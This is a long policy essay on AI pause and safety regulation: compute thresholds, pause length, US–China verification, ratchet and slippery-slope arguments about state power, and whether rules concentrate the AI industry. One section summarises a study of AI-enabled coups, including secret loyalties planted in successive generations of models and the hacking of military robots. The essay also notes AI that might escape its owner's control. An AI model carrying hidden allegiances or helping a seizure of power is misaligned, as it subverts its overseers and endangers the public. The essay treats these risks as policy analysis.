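People have already downloaded DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, and a ban would not remove those copies. MIRI's agreement is meant to preserve access to today's safe applications, so people could presumably keep using such models. The difficulty arises when people train the models further.

Regulators who set a compute threshold have to decide whether a downloaded model's earlier training counts towards the total. If it counts, a student who spends an afternoon adapting DeepSeek-R1 to answer chemistry questions exceeds the 10²⁴ limit, so enforcement would require the authorities to monitor what individuals do on their own machines. If it does not, a developer can start from a strong model and improve it in steps that each fall below the threshold, and this loophole would widen as training methods improve.

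The American bill goes further because it forbids people to possess a system with a precursor trait. If a published model can deceive people or speed up AI research, anyone who has a copy might be breaking the law. Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Someone who did not know what the model could do might escape punishment, but the police could find the copies only by searching people's computers. Of all the provisions in the three texts, this ban on possession comes closest to requiring the monitoring of every keystroke that Thiel predicted.

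Congress could avoid this by exempting individuals who hold models published before the law took effect and acting against websites that distribute new ones. The old copies would remain in use, and some could help with AI research, so g would be higher than if nobody had released them.

### How long a pause would have to last

A pause needs far less surveillance if it ends before small groups can build dangerous models. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause because development resumes automatically after a pause, whereas a moratorium lasts until society decides to end it. A moratorium is safer if the research goes badly, but because it has no fixed end date, nobody can promise that enforcement will stay limited to large data centres.

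Bostrom has come down on the side of short pauses. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. He counts only the interests of people now alive. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it at once raises life expectancy when

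(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%.

That calculation compares building it now with never building it. Bostrom then assumes that the risk falls as safety research advances, and finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years. A simplified version shows why. Someone with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year, so waiting another year is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a safe launch by more than about 2.5% of what it is now. If the risk starts at 50% and halves every two years, people should wait just under six years, until it is about 7%. If safety research achieves almost nothing, waiting gains little, so in the model it is usually best to go ahead early, unless the initial risk is extremely high, in which case it is best never to launch.

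In the middle case above, a household could reach the capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today in roughly six years. A pause as long as Bostrom's model often favours might therefore end before enforcement had to reach homes, though probably not before it had to reach small firms. MIRI's halt could last for decades, so it would continue long after enforcement had to reach homes unless the research restrictions worked very well.

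In many of the cases he considers, Bostrom favours developers reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". During a six-month pause, the compute needed to build such a model would fall by a factor of only 1.7, so few new builders could catch up. But the pause would come when the finished model was most valuable, giving its owner the strongest reason to break the rules.

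Bostrom warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. One obvious risk is that a pause remains in place after enforcement fails, so law-abiding companies stay paused while hidden projects benefit from more efficient methods. The least careful developer might then build the first superintelligence. A pause could also end in a sudden jump. If factories kept making chips throughout, the first company allowed to resume could train a model many times larger than any before it, with no experience of the sizes in between. MIRI would track new chips, which would at least show how large that jump might be.

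The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the support for speed in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper's conclusion depends heavily on leaving out future generations. Someone who counts everyone who might ever live would accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in extinction risk, and would also have to accept more intrusive enforcement. Bostrom leaves that analysis for later work.

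### China's consent

A ban in one country gains little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but no one else did, the next developer would probably reach the frontier in a couple of years. The agreement they propose therefore needs China from the start, and the other countries soon after.

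The two governments had an opportunity to discuss limits on AI in September, when President Xi Jinping visited Washington. Sanders urged Trump to raise such limits with Xi, including a ban on superintelligence, and Khanna asked for an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards. The same week, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reported. Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as he wrote on 30 November in a passage quoted by Common Dreams.

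Prohibitionists answer that China would lose as much as anyone from a machine it could not control. Ord adds that racing to superintelligence in order to dominate or disarm the other side is not a workable strategy. These are good reasons for China to want everyone to stop, but each country would do better still if only the other one stopped, which is why verification matters so much. MIRI's agreement would let the United States and China each gather their own evidence, so neither would have to trust a joint inspectorate. Its drafters admit that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the American lead would disappear.

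The effect on surveillance would differ between the United States and China. American inspectors would work under the scrutiny of courts and a free press. China's government would have an international duty to find hidden chips and question researchers, and Chinese citizens would have little protection if the government used that duty as an excuse to investigate something else. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but think the risk is smaller than on the present course, in which governments may use advanced AI for mass surveillance.

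Britain is trying something much less demanding. Sobel wants AI safety to be part of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Governments could do all of that without tracking chips or restricting research. China belongs to the G20, so the negotiations should show whether it will accept independent checks on its developers. A ban would require far more intrusive checks.

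## Whether emergency and safety powers tend to grow

None of the AI bills before Congress would immediately create a police state. People who fear that outcome expect it to come later, as officials stretch modest powers and legislators add to them. Friedrich Hayek, Robert Higgs and Eugene Volokh each described a way this could happen.

### Hayek on planning and general rules

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a democracy that tries to plan its whole economy tends towards dictatorship. In his account, voters may agree that there should be a plan without agreeing on what it should achieve. Parliament cannot settle thousands of conflicts between different people's needs by majority vote, so it hands them to experts. The experts have no general rule for deciding whose needs come first, and they end up imposing their own preferences. Parliament still hesitates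 to give up the most important decisions, and the public starts to call for one leader who can get things done. Hayek thought Germany had reached that stage before Hitler took power.

In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek criticises only planning meant to replace competition, and accepts that competition "can bear some admixture of regulation". He had no objection in principle to bans on poisonous substances, limits on working hours or sanitary rules, if the benefits exceeded the costs. He also wanted the state to help organise insurance against sickness and accidents, and to act against disasters that individuals cannot guard against. The libertarian economist Walter Block, in *Hayek's Road to Serfdom*, calls Hayek's support for laissez-faire "lukewarm, at best".

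Hayek objected to laws that let officials decide each case on its merits, because nobody can plan around such decisions. The FRONTIER Act would have evaluators weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risks. People disagree about that balance, so it is the kind of choice Hayek did not want to leave to experts. A rule against releasing models that help novices make pathogens would be closer to the kind of law he accepted.

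He also described how state control can begin with industry. If companies suppress competition and plan their industry among themselves, consumers are at their mercy. The state must then either restore competition or control the monopolies, and he expected that control to become steadily more detailed. A slowdown agreed among AI companies could start this process even without a regulator.

*The Freedom of the Prices* (Makovi, 2016) describes a dispute over how far the warning in Hayek's book extends. Andrew Farrant and Edward McPhail argue that Hayek later applied it to the welfare state, and that it must be wrong because welfare states have not become totalitarian. Bruce Caldwell replies that the book was only about full central planning. Makovi agrees with Caldwell about the book's target, but thinks its reasoning also counts against detailed regulation, which he calls a "light" form of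 command socialism. If Caldwell is right, the book contains no prediction about AI safety rules. On Farrant and McPhail's reading, eighty years of mixed economies count against the prediction, though not against Hayek's preference for general rules.

### Higgs's ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs put more weight on emergencies. According to Econlib's summary of his book *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the US federal government grew mainly through the two world wars and the Great Depression. It took on new powers in each crisis and later gave up many of them, but never all. Higgs called this a ratchet effect. Federal spending, for example, rose from about 10% of GDP in 1940 to over 40% in 1944, and was still more than 11% in 1948.

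In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs treats spending as only one part of government growth and criticises economists for ignoring changes in what governments do and what people expect of them. His example is the generation of lawyers and academics who served in Washington during the Second World War. They went home with a taste for power and a network of contacts, and influenced American foreign policy for decades. An AI agency might have a similar lasting influence, because the careers of its staff and the evaluators it licensed would depend on AI oversight.

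This broader version of the theory is more realistic but harder to refute, since a power can disappear while the attitudes behind it remain. Coyne and Hall use the ratchet to explain both the growth of the American nuclear arsenal and its reduction. The arsenal peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and has since fallen below 4,000. This fits the theory because the United States still has more warheads than it had before the crisis. But a theory that fits a fall of almost 90% is little help in predicting how far any other power will shrink.

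The attack on Hugging Face in July has so far led to a voluntary accord and several bills, but no new federal law that lets officials stop a model. Higgs's theory suggests the larger expansion would follow a worse event, such as an attack that killed people. Legislators would then be in a hurry, which is a reason to set limits on emergency powers beforehand.

### Volokh's slippery slopes

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh defines a slippery slope as any case where a decision you like makes it materially more likely that other people will later make one you oppose. This can happen even if the two decisions are clearly distinct and nobody's principles change.

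Volokh gives the example of street cameras. Suppose that 20% of voters oppose them, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it, but 30% of each group that wants cameras thinks they cost too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition gets only 42% of the vote, but one for cameras alone gets 56% and passes. Once the cameras are up, their cost no longer deters anyone, and a proposal to add face recognition passes with 60%, so the voters who wanted cameras without it have helped to bring it about.

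A national register of AI chips could have the same effect. It would be expensive to create, but a later government could cheaply use it to tax computing power or to find developers it disliked. ControlAI's draft limits what officials may do with its register of computing customers, but a later parliament could remove that limit.

Another of Volokh's mechanisms starts with weak enforcement. Some people mildly oppose a law but object more strongly to others flouting it, so once it exists they vote to enforce it strictly. Amodei's proposed waiting period might produce this reaction if companies avoided it by improving their models in small steps. People who had doubted the need for a wait might then support having inspectors log every experiment.

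Officials' assurances that a restriction will go no further offer little protection. In 1993 a health official in Princeton, New Jersey, said that restricting cigarette machines would not lead to a total ban on smoking in public places. The official's commission later banned smoking in restaurants and taverns, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments*. The prediction was wrong, though many people would welcome the outcome.

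Volokh thinks it can be reasonable to be suspicious of small proposals from groups that also want much larger ones. By that reasoning, opponents of a ban on superintelligence should scrutinise ControlAI's narrower plan for an emergency shutdown of data centres. But he also warns that this suspicion can defeat useful laws. He suggests a firm limit, such as a constitutional right, so that people can vote for a modest rule without fearing that it will lead to a broader one. Limiting an AI regulator to a short list of hazards and subjecting it to court review could reassure its critics in the same way, although Congress can change a statute much more easily than the Constitution.

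### Tests of economic and political freedom

Hayek and the economist Milton Friedman held that a country cannot have political freedom without economic freedom. Lawson and Clark (2010), in *Examining the Hayek-Friedman hypothesis on economic and political freedom*, tested this in up to 123 countries since 1970. They compared Freedom House's ratings of political freedom with the Economic Freedom of the World index, which covers government size, the legal system, money, trade and regulation. They found relatively few cases of high political freedom without high economic freedom, and the number was falling.

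According to *You have nothing to lose but your chains?* (Benzecry, Reinarts and Smith, 2024), Hayek made a narrower claim, that political freedom could not survive state ownership of the means of production. The paper compared state ownership with political civil liberties, using expert ratings from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), and found only temporary exceptions, in countries such as Belarus and Ukraine during transitions. An earlier version (Reinarts, Benzecry and Smith, 2023) used data going back to 1789 and also tested mixed economies with moderate to heavy state ownership, where it found only a few clear exceptions.

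These results apply more to a single AI project than to safety rules. If AI came to do most of the world's work, a government that owned the only frontier models would own much of the means of production.

Another line of research asks whether changes in a country's institutions last. A simple model of a country's rating x in year t is

xₜ = a + ρxₜ₋₁ + eₜ,

where a is a constant and e is that year's shock. If ρ is 1, which statisticians call a unit root, the effect of a shock never fades. If ρ is 0.9, half of it is gone in about seven years. *How Are Institutions Related?* (2010) found that changes to most political and economic institutions were permanent. But O'Reilly and Murphy (2025), in *Freedom from unit roots?*, revisited a closely related study with more years of data, newer tests and V-Dem's measure of democracy. They found no unit root in either democracy or economic freedom across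 the full set of countries. Even a unit root would not be evidence of a ratchet, because it makes losses of government power last just as long as gains.

In *Economic freedom and academic freedom across nations*, Berggren and Bjørnskov (2024) came closer to testing regulation itself. They expected governments that interfere heavily in the economy to also interfere in universities, and compared the five parts of the economic index with V-Dem's ratings of academic freedom. Countries with a stronger rule of law consistently had more academic freedom. Lighter regulation was also associated with more academic freedom, but only in some versions of the analysis. The size of government had no systematic relationship with academic freedom. The study was exploratory, and they made no strong causal claims.

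These studies bear only loosely on safety rules because they rate whole economies, and a new AI agency would barely change a country's score. Switzerland and Denmark score highly for both economic and political freedom, and both require official approval for new medicines. The comparisons also cannot show whether a modest rule in one industry grew into something larger. The result about the rule of law is probably the most useful for AI policy, since it suggests that courts and equal treatment may matter more than how much the government regulates.

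### Nuclear energy

Nuclear energy has been subject to both central control and safety regulation. On 14 June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority to the United Nations. In his speech, which the Atomic Archive reproduces as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said the authority should own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), that included all uranium mining and enrichment. The authority would license countries and their citizens to do less dangerous work, including most research and some power generation. It would therefore have monopolised some activities and regulated others, and Baruch expected the boundary between them to move as knowledge improved.

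Baruch thought ownership would make inspection easier. If only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, inspectors who found anyone else running one would know it was illegal without having to work out what it was for. The authority would also have the sole right to research atomic explosives, so that it would know enough to recognise misuse. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the American report behind the plan had warned that a body that only enforced rules would know too little to spot new threats. An AI regulator that doesn't build AI could have the same problem.

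Baruch wanted swift punishment for violators, with no veto for the great powers. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile, but only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb first and would not give up its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Congress had meanwhile created a national monopoly over fissile material and reactors with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act also restricted information about atomic weapons and energy, even if a private scientist had discovered it, and allowed the death penalty for passing secrets with intent to harm the United States.

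The government's monopoly on reactors lasted eight years. By 1954 Britain and the Soviet Union both had the bomb, so American secrecy protected less than before. President Eisenhower wanted to promote peaceful uses abroad, and American companies wanted to enter the business. The 1954 act let them build and own reactors under licence, and in 1964 Congress let them own the fuel as well. Central control had given way to regulation in the middle of the Cold War, although the government kept its monopoly on bombs and many of the secrecy rules.

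Safety requirements became stricter and more numerous in the 1970s, and American utilities ordered no new reactors between 1979 and 2007. Critics blame the regulators, but high interest rates and slow growth in electricity demand also discouraged investment. This history supports the fear that safety rules can stifle an industry, but not the fear that they lead back to state ownership.

Countries settled for international inspection of nuclear programmes. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, promotes nuclear power and checks that countries do not divert material to weapons, but does not run their nuclear industries. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons must accept inspections of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers need not. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from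 them. The agency responded with a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but only in countries that agree to it.

The agency's powers therefore grew after a crisis, much as Higgs would expect, but it still had far less authority than Baruch had proposed. Control has been weaker as a result. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, and nine countries now have nuclear weapons.

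### Temporary halts

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Researchers complied, and the following February a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with precautions that depended on the risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health made similar precautions a condition of funding in 1976, then relaxed them as experience showed the danger was smaller than many had feared. Congress considered a law but did not pass one, so no agency had a statutory power to defend.

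Other halts lasted longer or came back:

| Halt | Began | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | 1958 | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, with no end date. |
| Running Germany's oldest nuclear reactors | 2011 | A three-month suspension led to a law closing every reactor. The last ones shut in 2023. |
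| American funding for research that could make certain viruses more dangerous | 2014 | The government replaced the pause with case-by-case review in 2017. President Trump ordered a new suspension in 2025. |
| American trials of pregnancies from gene-edited embryos | 2015 | Congress stopped regulators from considering applications for one year, and has repeatedly renewed the ban. |

Germany's three-month nuclear suspension is the clearest case of a temporary halt becoming permanent. But an earlier government had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power, so the suspension revived an old policy.

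### Surveillance and encryption

After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. In 2006 a secret court approved the programme under the Patriot Act, which let the government demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The court interpreted "relevant" to include almost everyone's records, so a power to investigate suspects came to cover most of the population.

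The public learned of this in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, leaked documents about it. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the Patriot Act did not allow the programme, and Congress ended bulk collection. The provision behind it expired in 2020. But a separate law from 2008 lets the agency intercept foreigners' communications without individual warrants, including their conversations with Americans. Congress renewed that law in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and in 2024 it also expanded the range of companies that have to help. This partial retreat fits Econlib's description of surveillance after 2001 as another example of Higgs's ratchet.

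Controls on encryption, by contrast, loosened. During the Cold War the United States classed encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. In the early 1990s officials readily allowed exports only of weak products, typically those with 40-bit keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, so the same machine could have found a 40-bit key in about three seconds.

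American software companies were losing sales to foreign rivals that offered stronger encryption, and online shopping needed strong encryption too. Campaigners also argued in court that the export controls violated free speech. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export most commercial encryption products after a technical review. Software was easy to copy across borders, so the controls had mainly burdened people who obeyed them. Open-weight AI models are also easy to copy, but chips are not, so controls on chips may last longer.

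### What separates the powers that grew from those that shrank

Controls on reactors and encryption loosened when they were costing well-organised companies money and foreign competitors had made them less useful. The DNA rules loosened because scientists could test the danger and found it smaller than they had feared. Telephone surveillance grew while it affected many people slightly without their knowledge, and it shrank after the public found out. Expiry dates helped to end one surveillance power, but Congress kept renewing another.

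If the same pattern holds for AI, a power to block model releases would face strong resistance, because large companies can afford lawyers and would notice at once if officials used it. Powers over chip buyers, researchers or users' conversations would be more likely to grow, especially if officials could use them in secret. But companies can weaken a good rule as easily as a bad one, and AI may prove at least as dangerous as people feared.

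Safety powers can also grow without becoming central control. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people, Congress required drug companies to show that new medicines were safe. In 1962, it required them to show that new medicines worked. The Food and Drug Administration gained power both times, but it does not make the drugs or choose which companies may develop them, and courts and Congress can overrule it. The Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* argues that freedom has always depended on power "being answerable to more than one authority at a time", and never on power being small.

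A handful of famous cases cannot establish any of these explanations. Suppose someone compares seven powers and considers 20 features that might explain why some grew and others shrank. If a coin flip decided whether each power had each feature, there would still be about a 15% chance that at least one feature matched all seven outcomes. The outcomes are also open to interpretation, since telephone surveillance both grew and shrank, and people remember dramatic cases better than the many safety rules that hardly changed. The cases do refute the claim that such powers never recede, since that takes only one counterexample, but they cannot show how likely an AI regulator's powers are to grow.

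## Whether rules or their absence concentrate the AI industry

Opponents of AI regulation expect safety rules to leave the industry to the few companies that can afford to comply. Supporters expect the price of chips to concentrate the industry in much the same way even without rules. Both could be right, so it matters which effect is larger.

### The industry in late 2026

Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was running at roughly $50 billion in September, though the two companies calculate the figure differently, as Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* explains.

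Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American competition agencies call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. If two firms together have 60% of a market, the index is at least 1,800, because an even split gives 30² + 30² = 1,800 and any other split gives more. OpenAI and Anthropic probably receive more than 60% of what customers pay for frontier models, although Google's AI revenue is hard to separate from the rest of its business.

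*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains, measures concentration by counting models instead of money and gets a very different result. Its concentration index for individual developers was only about 490 in 2025, but its sample contains 164 "frontier" models from that year, so many were well below the best. When the paper groups developers by country, the index rises to about 5,539 in 2026, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese.

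Computing power is concentrated too, but it is mostly owned by companies that rent it out. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was using only 10% to 15% of the total, and all the leading developers together probably used less than half, though it expects their share to grow. Anthropic alone has signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing.

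HotAir puts the training compute of today's frontier models at about 10²⁷ FLOP. That takes about 700 million chip-hours on H100 chips at 40% efficiency, which would cost $1.4 billion at $2 per chip-hour. Newer chips are cheaper to use, but this estimate excludes salaries and failed experiments. A leading model cost about $100 million in 2023.

Open-weight models are not far behind the best proprietary ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the best proprietary models by 93 days and that Amazon's Ergo trailed them by 177. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the lag at 4.4 months. Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster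 Than Before*. Some of these figures may understate the lag. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to train for.

Few people could run the best open models themselves. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's setup for it uses at least 64 AI chips. Open models also earn little. They made up eight of the ten most used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, but providers of closed models had taken 96% of model revenue there between May and September 2025.

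### Why AI may centralise without rules

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so the developer with the most customers has the lowest average cost. *AI and the Economy* (2026) concludes that industries that rely heavily on AI naturally become more concentrated than others. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds that the advantage grows over time, since computing power produces better models, which bring in revenue to buy more computing power.

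Data could also concentrate the industry. In a mathematical model from *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), customers' use of an AI system generates data that improves the next version, which attracts more customers. Competition survives while developers train mainly on public text. Once user feedback and AI-generated data matter enough, the market tips towards a natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. The paper therefore favours making companies share data.

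Recent events do not fit this prediction well. OpenAI was much larger than Anthropic at the start of 2025, but Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion that year and reached $65 billion by July 2026 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). The two companies' best public models were tied on Epoch AI's capability index in November (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). If data from users gave the larger company a decisive advantage, OpenAI should have stayed ahead.

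Recursive self-improvement could widen the gap in capability between two developers even if their gap in time stays the same. If one developer automates much of its research three months before a rival, and automation makes progress four times as fast, the leader makes a year's worth of ordinary progress in those three months. The rival then gets the same boost and still reaches each milestone three months later, but the gap between what the two companies' models can do has quadrupled. METR found that AI was already nearly doubling the pace of Anthropic's progress, which would make a three-month lead worth almost six months of unaided work. Estimates like Raschka's, which measure leads in days, would not show this difference.

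A leading company can also act as a gatekeeper without help from the state. In mid-2026 Anthropic adopted a policy that could secretly degrade its AI's answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. It reversed the policy after researchers objected, according to *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026).

### Pope on control and pauses

Quintin Pope argued in the 2023 debate on pausing AI that the technology centralises power by default, because scale favours rich organisations and because AIs are much easier to control than people. A developer decides everything a model sees, can reward exactly the behaviour it wants, and can restore the model to an earlier state and try again. Rulers have always had to earn the loyalty of the people they depended on, but Pope expected governments, companies and the wealthy to be able to buy loyal intelligence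 directly.

Belrose cited Pope's essay when warning that a global pause could lead to tyranny, but Pope's view of pauses was mixed. He thought a pause that stopped only half the leading companies would probably increase centralisation, because the other half would pull further ahead. He expected that a pause binding all of them equally would very likely reduce it by letting others catch up. He also suggested that regulation might reduce centralisation on average, since countries that were behind in AI would probably have looser rules.

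He worried most about an approval panel with broad discretion over how people could use AI. Control of such a panel would be a political prize, and its staff would have a reason never to admit that anyone had solved the safety problem. He wanted any panel to rule only on narrow safety concerns, using objective measures where possible. He also wanted the law to prevent large and lasting differences between the AI available to the public and the AI available to officials and the rich.

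Pope's claim that AIs are easy to control looks weaker since the attack on Hugging Face. His fear of centralisation partly depends on that claim, because an owner gains little from AIs that do not obey. But an AI could obey well enough to make its owner powerful and still sometimes escape control.

### How a few people could seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden, describes what such an owner could do. Someone who seizes a country today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse. AI that could do all their jobs would remove that check and might let one person take power and keep it.

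The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and strategy. It describes three ways in which that AI could help a plotter:

- Open loyalty: a president, as commander-in-chief, insists that military robots obey presidential orders, and nobody settles what they should do if an order is illegal.
- Secret loyalty: a chief executive tells AI researchers to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of models. Each generation passes it on, until the army buys a system that contains it.
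- Exclusive access: a few people keep the best AI for themselves and use it to hack an army's robots, or to design and build weapons in secret.

A plotter might not need the whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other units stayed out of the way.

Forethought wants developers to train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone build secret loyalties into AI or bypass a company's security. It also says that no individual should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies should use AI from several suppliers to develop their military AI. It wants governments to oversee the development of AI weapons and not to use AI for partisan advantage. It says developers should share AI that is good at planning and strategy with the public or, if that is too dangerous, with auditors and legislators as well as the executive branch.

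Developers would enforce these rules by logging what their staff do with the models and giving independent auditors access to the models, training data and code. Security measures would also have to apply to the chief executive. Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards, but expects other powerful people to resist. It also thinks many potential plotters would act only if an easy opportunity arose.

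Several of these measures are forms of regulation, so these rules would help spread power. Other safety rules could concentrate it, as Howard feared, if they kept a dangerous model from the public but not from its developer or the government.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. On average, the experts gave the centralisation of power more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with practical safeguards. They also ranked racing between developers among the five most severe risks, so they did not think more competition would simply solve the problem. These figures are summaries of opinion, not measured frequencies.

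### What regulation has done to other industries

The best-known recent evidence that rules help large companies comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and counting visitors. Shortly after the law took effect, the sites were using 15% fewer suppliers. They were more likely to drop small ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. Both changes had faded overall by the end of the year, but they persisted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

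The effect on mobile apps was larger. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that the number of new ones fell by half.

Compliance also burdens small banks more than large ones. In a survey that Drew Dahl, Andrew Meyer and Michelle Neely reported in *Scale Matters* (2016), it took up 8.7% of non-interest expenses at American banks with less than $100 million in assets and 2.9% at those with $1 billion to $10 billion.

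Research on drugs and medical devices suggests that regulation can either strengthen leading companies or hold them back. Lacy Glenn Thomas's *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) concluded that American drug regulation badly damaged research at small companies, while large ones gained sales because they faced less competition. But Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of medical device waited 34% longer than those that followed. An AI regulator might likewise take longest to review the most advanced model, which would delay the leader more than its rivals.

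The effect is harder to find across the whole economy. Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok compared American industries in *Is Regulation to Blame for the Decline in American Entrepreneurship?* (2018) and found that federal regulation could not explain why people were starting fewer businesses.

None of these results shows that companies captured their regulators, because fixed costs hurt small firms even when officials are honest. In *Protection without Capture* (2004), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter showed that a cautious regulator deciding on approvals can end up favouring established companies simply because it knows more about them. An honest regulator's rules can therefore still concentrate an industry.

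### How thresholds change the result

The GDPR applies to companies of every size, with only minor exemptions, whereas most AI safety bills exempt small developers. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 40% of revenue for a developer with $50 million in revenue and about 0.02% for Anthropic. A law that applies only above $500 million in revenue exempts the small developer, but a company that just passes that threshold goes from spending nothing on compliance to spending about 4% of its revenue.

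Some companies stay small to avoid rules that apply above a certain size. In France, where many labour laws start to apply at 50 employees, Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found an unusually large number of firms with 49 employees or slightly fewer (*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, 2016). Exempting small firms can also leave mid-sized firms with the heaviest burden. Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic estimated in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023) that compliance takes the largest share of the wage bill at firms with about 500 employees. Smaller firms are exempt from many rules, while larger firms can spread the cost across a bigger business.

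A different weakness of compute thresholds is that they become outdated. HotAir complains that a draft Anthropic circulated in Congress sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, about 1% of what today's frontier models use. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold set at the frontier falls to 1% of it in less than three years. HotAir's complaint would be strong against a bill without a financial test like the one in Anthropic's June framework.

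The cost of training still keeps out far more companies than a well-designed safety rule would. A $20 million compliance programme is about 1.4% of the estimated price of one leading training run. The delay caused by compliance could matter more than the expense, since an open-weight rival can catch up with a new model in three or four months.

That rivalry is also a problem for the cartel charge. A cartel has to keep outsiders from undercutting it, and HotAir itself argues that the proposed law would bind only American companies and that Chinese models can be up to 30 times cheaper. Slowing the American leaders would then help Moonshot catch up. The rules would protect the leaders only if the government also kept Chinese models out of the American market or made it too risky for anyone to publish model weights. Anyone worried about a cartel should therefore look closely at import bans and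 the rules for open models.

The American Conservative argues that frontier companies want a slowdown because they are losing money. Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, according to a leaked prospectus cited by Business Today. But PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* notes that the company reported an adjusted operating margin of 11% in the third quarter of 2026, its second adjusted profit in a row. Adjusted figures leave out some costs, so losses could still be a motive, but Anthropic's need for a cartel is less obvious than it was.

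### Whether the evaluators are independent

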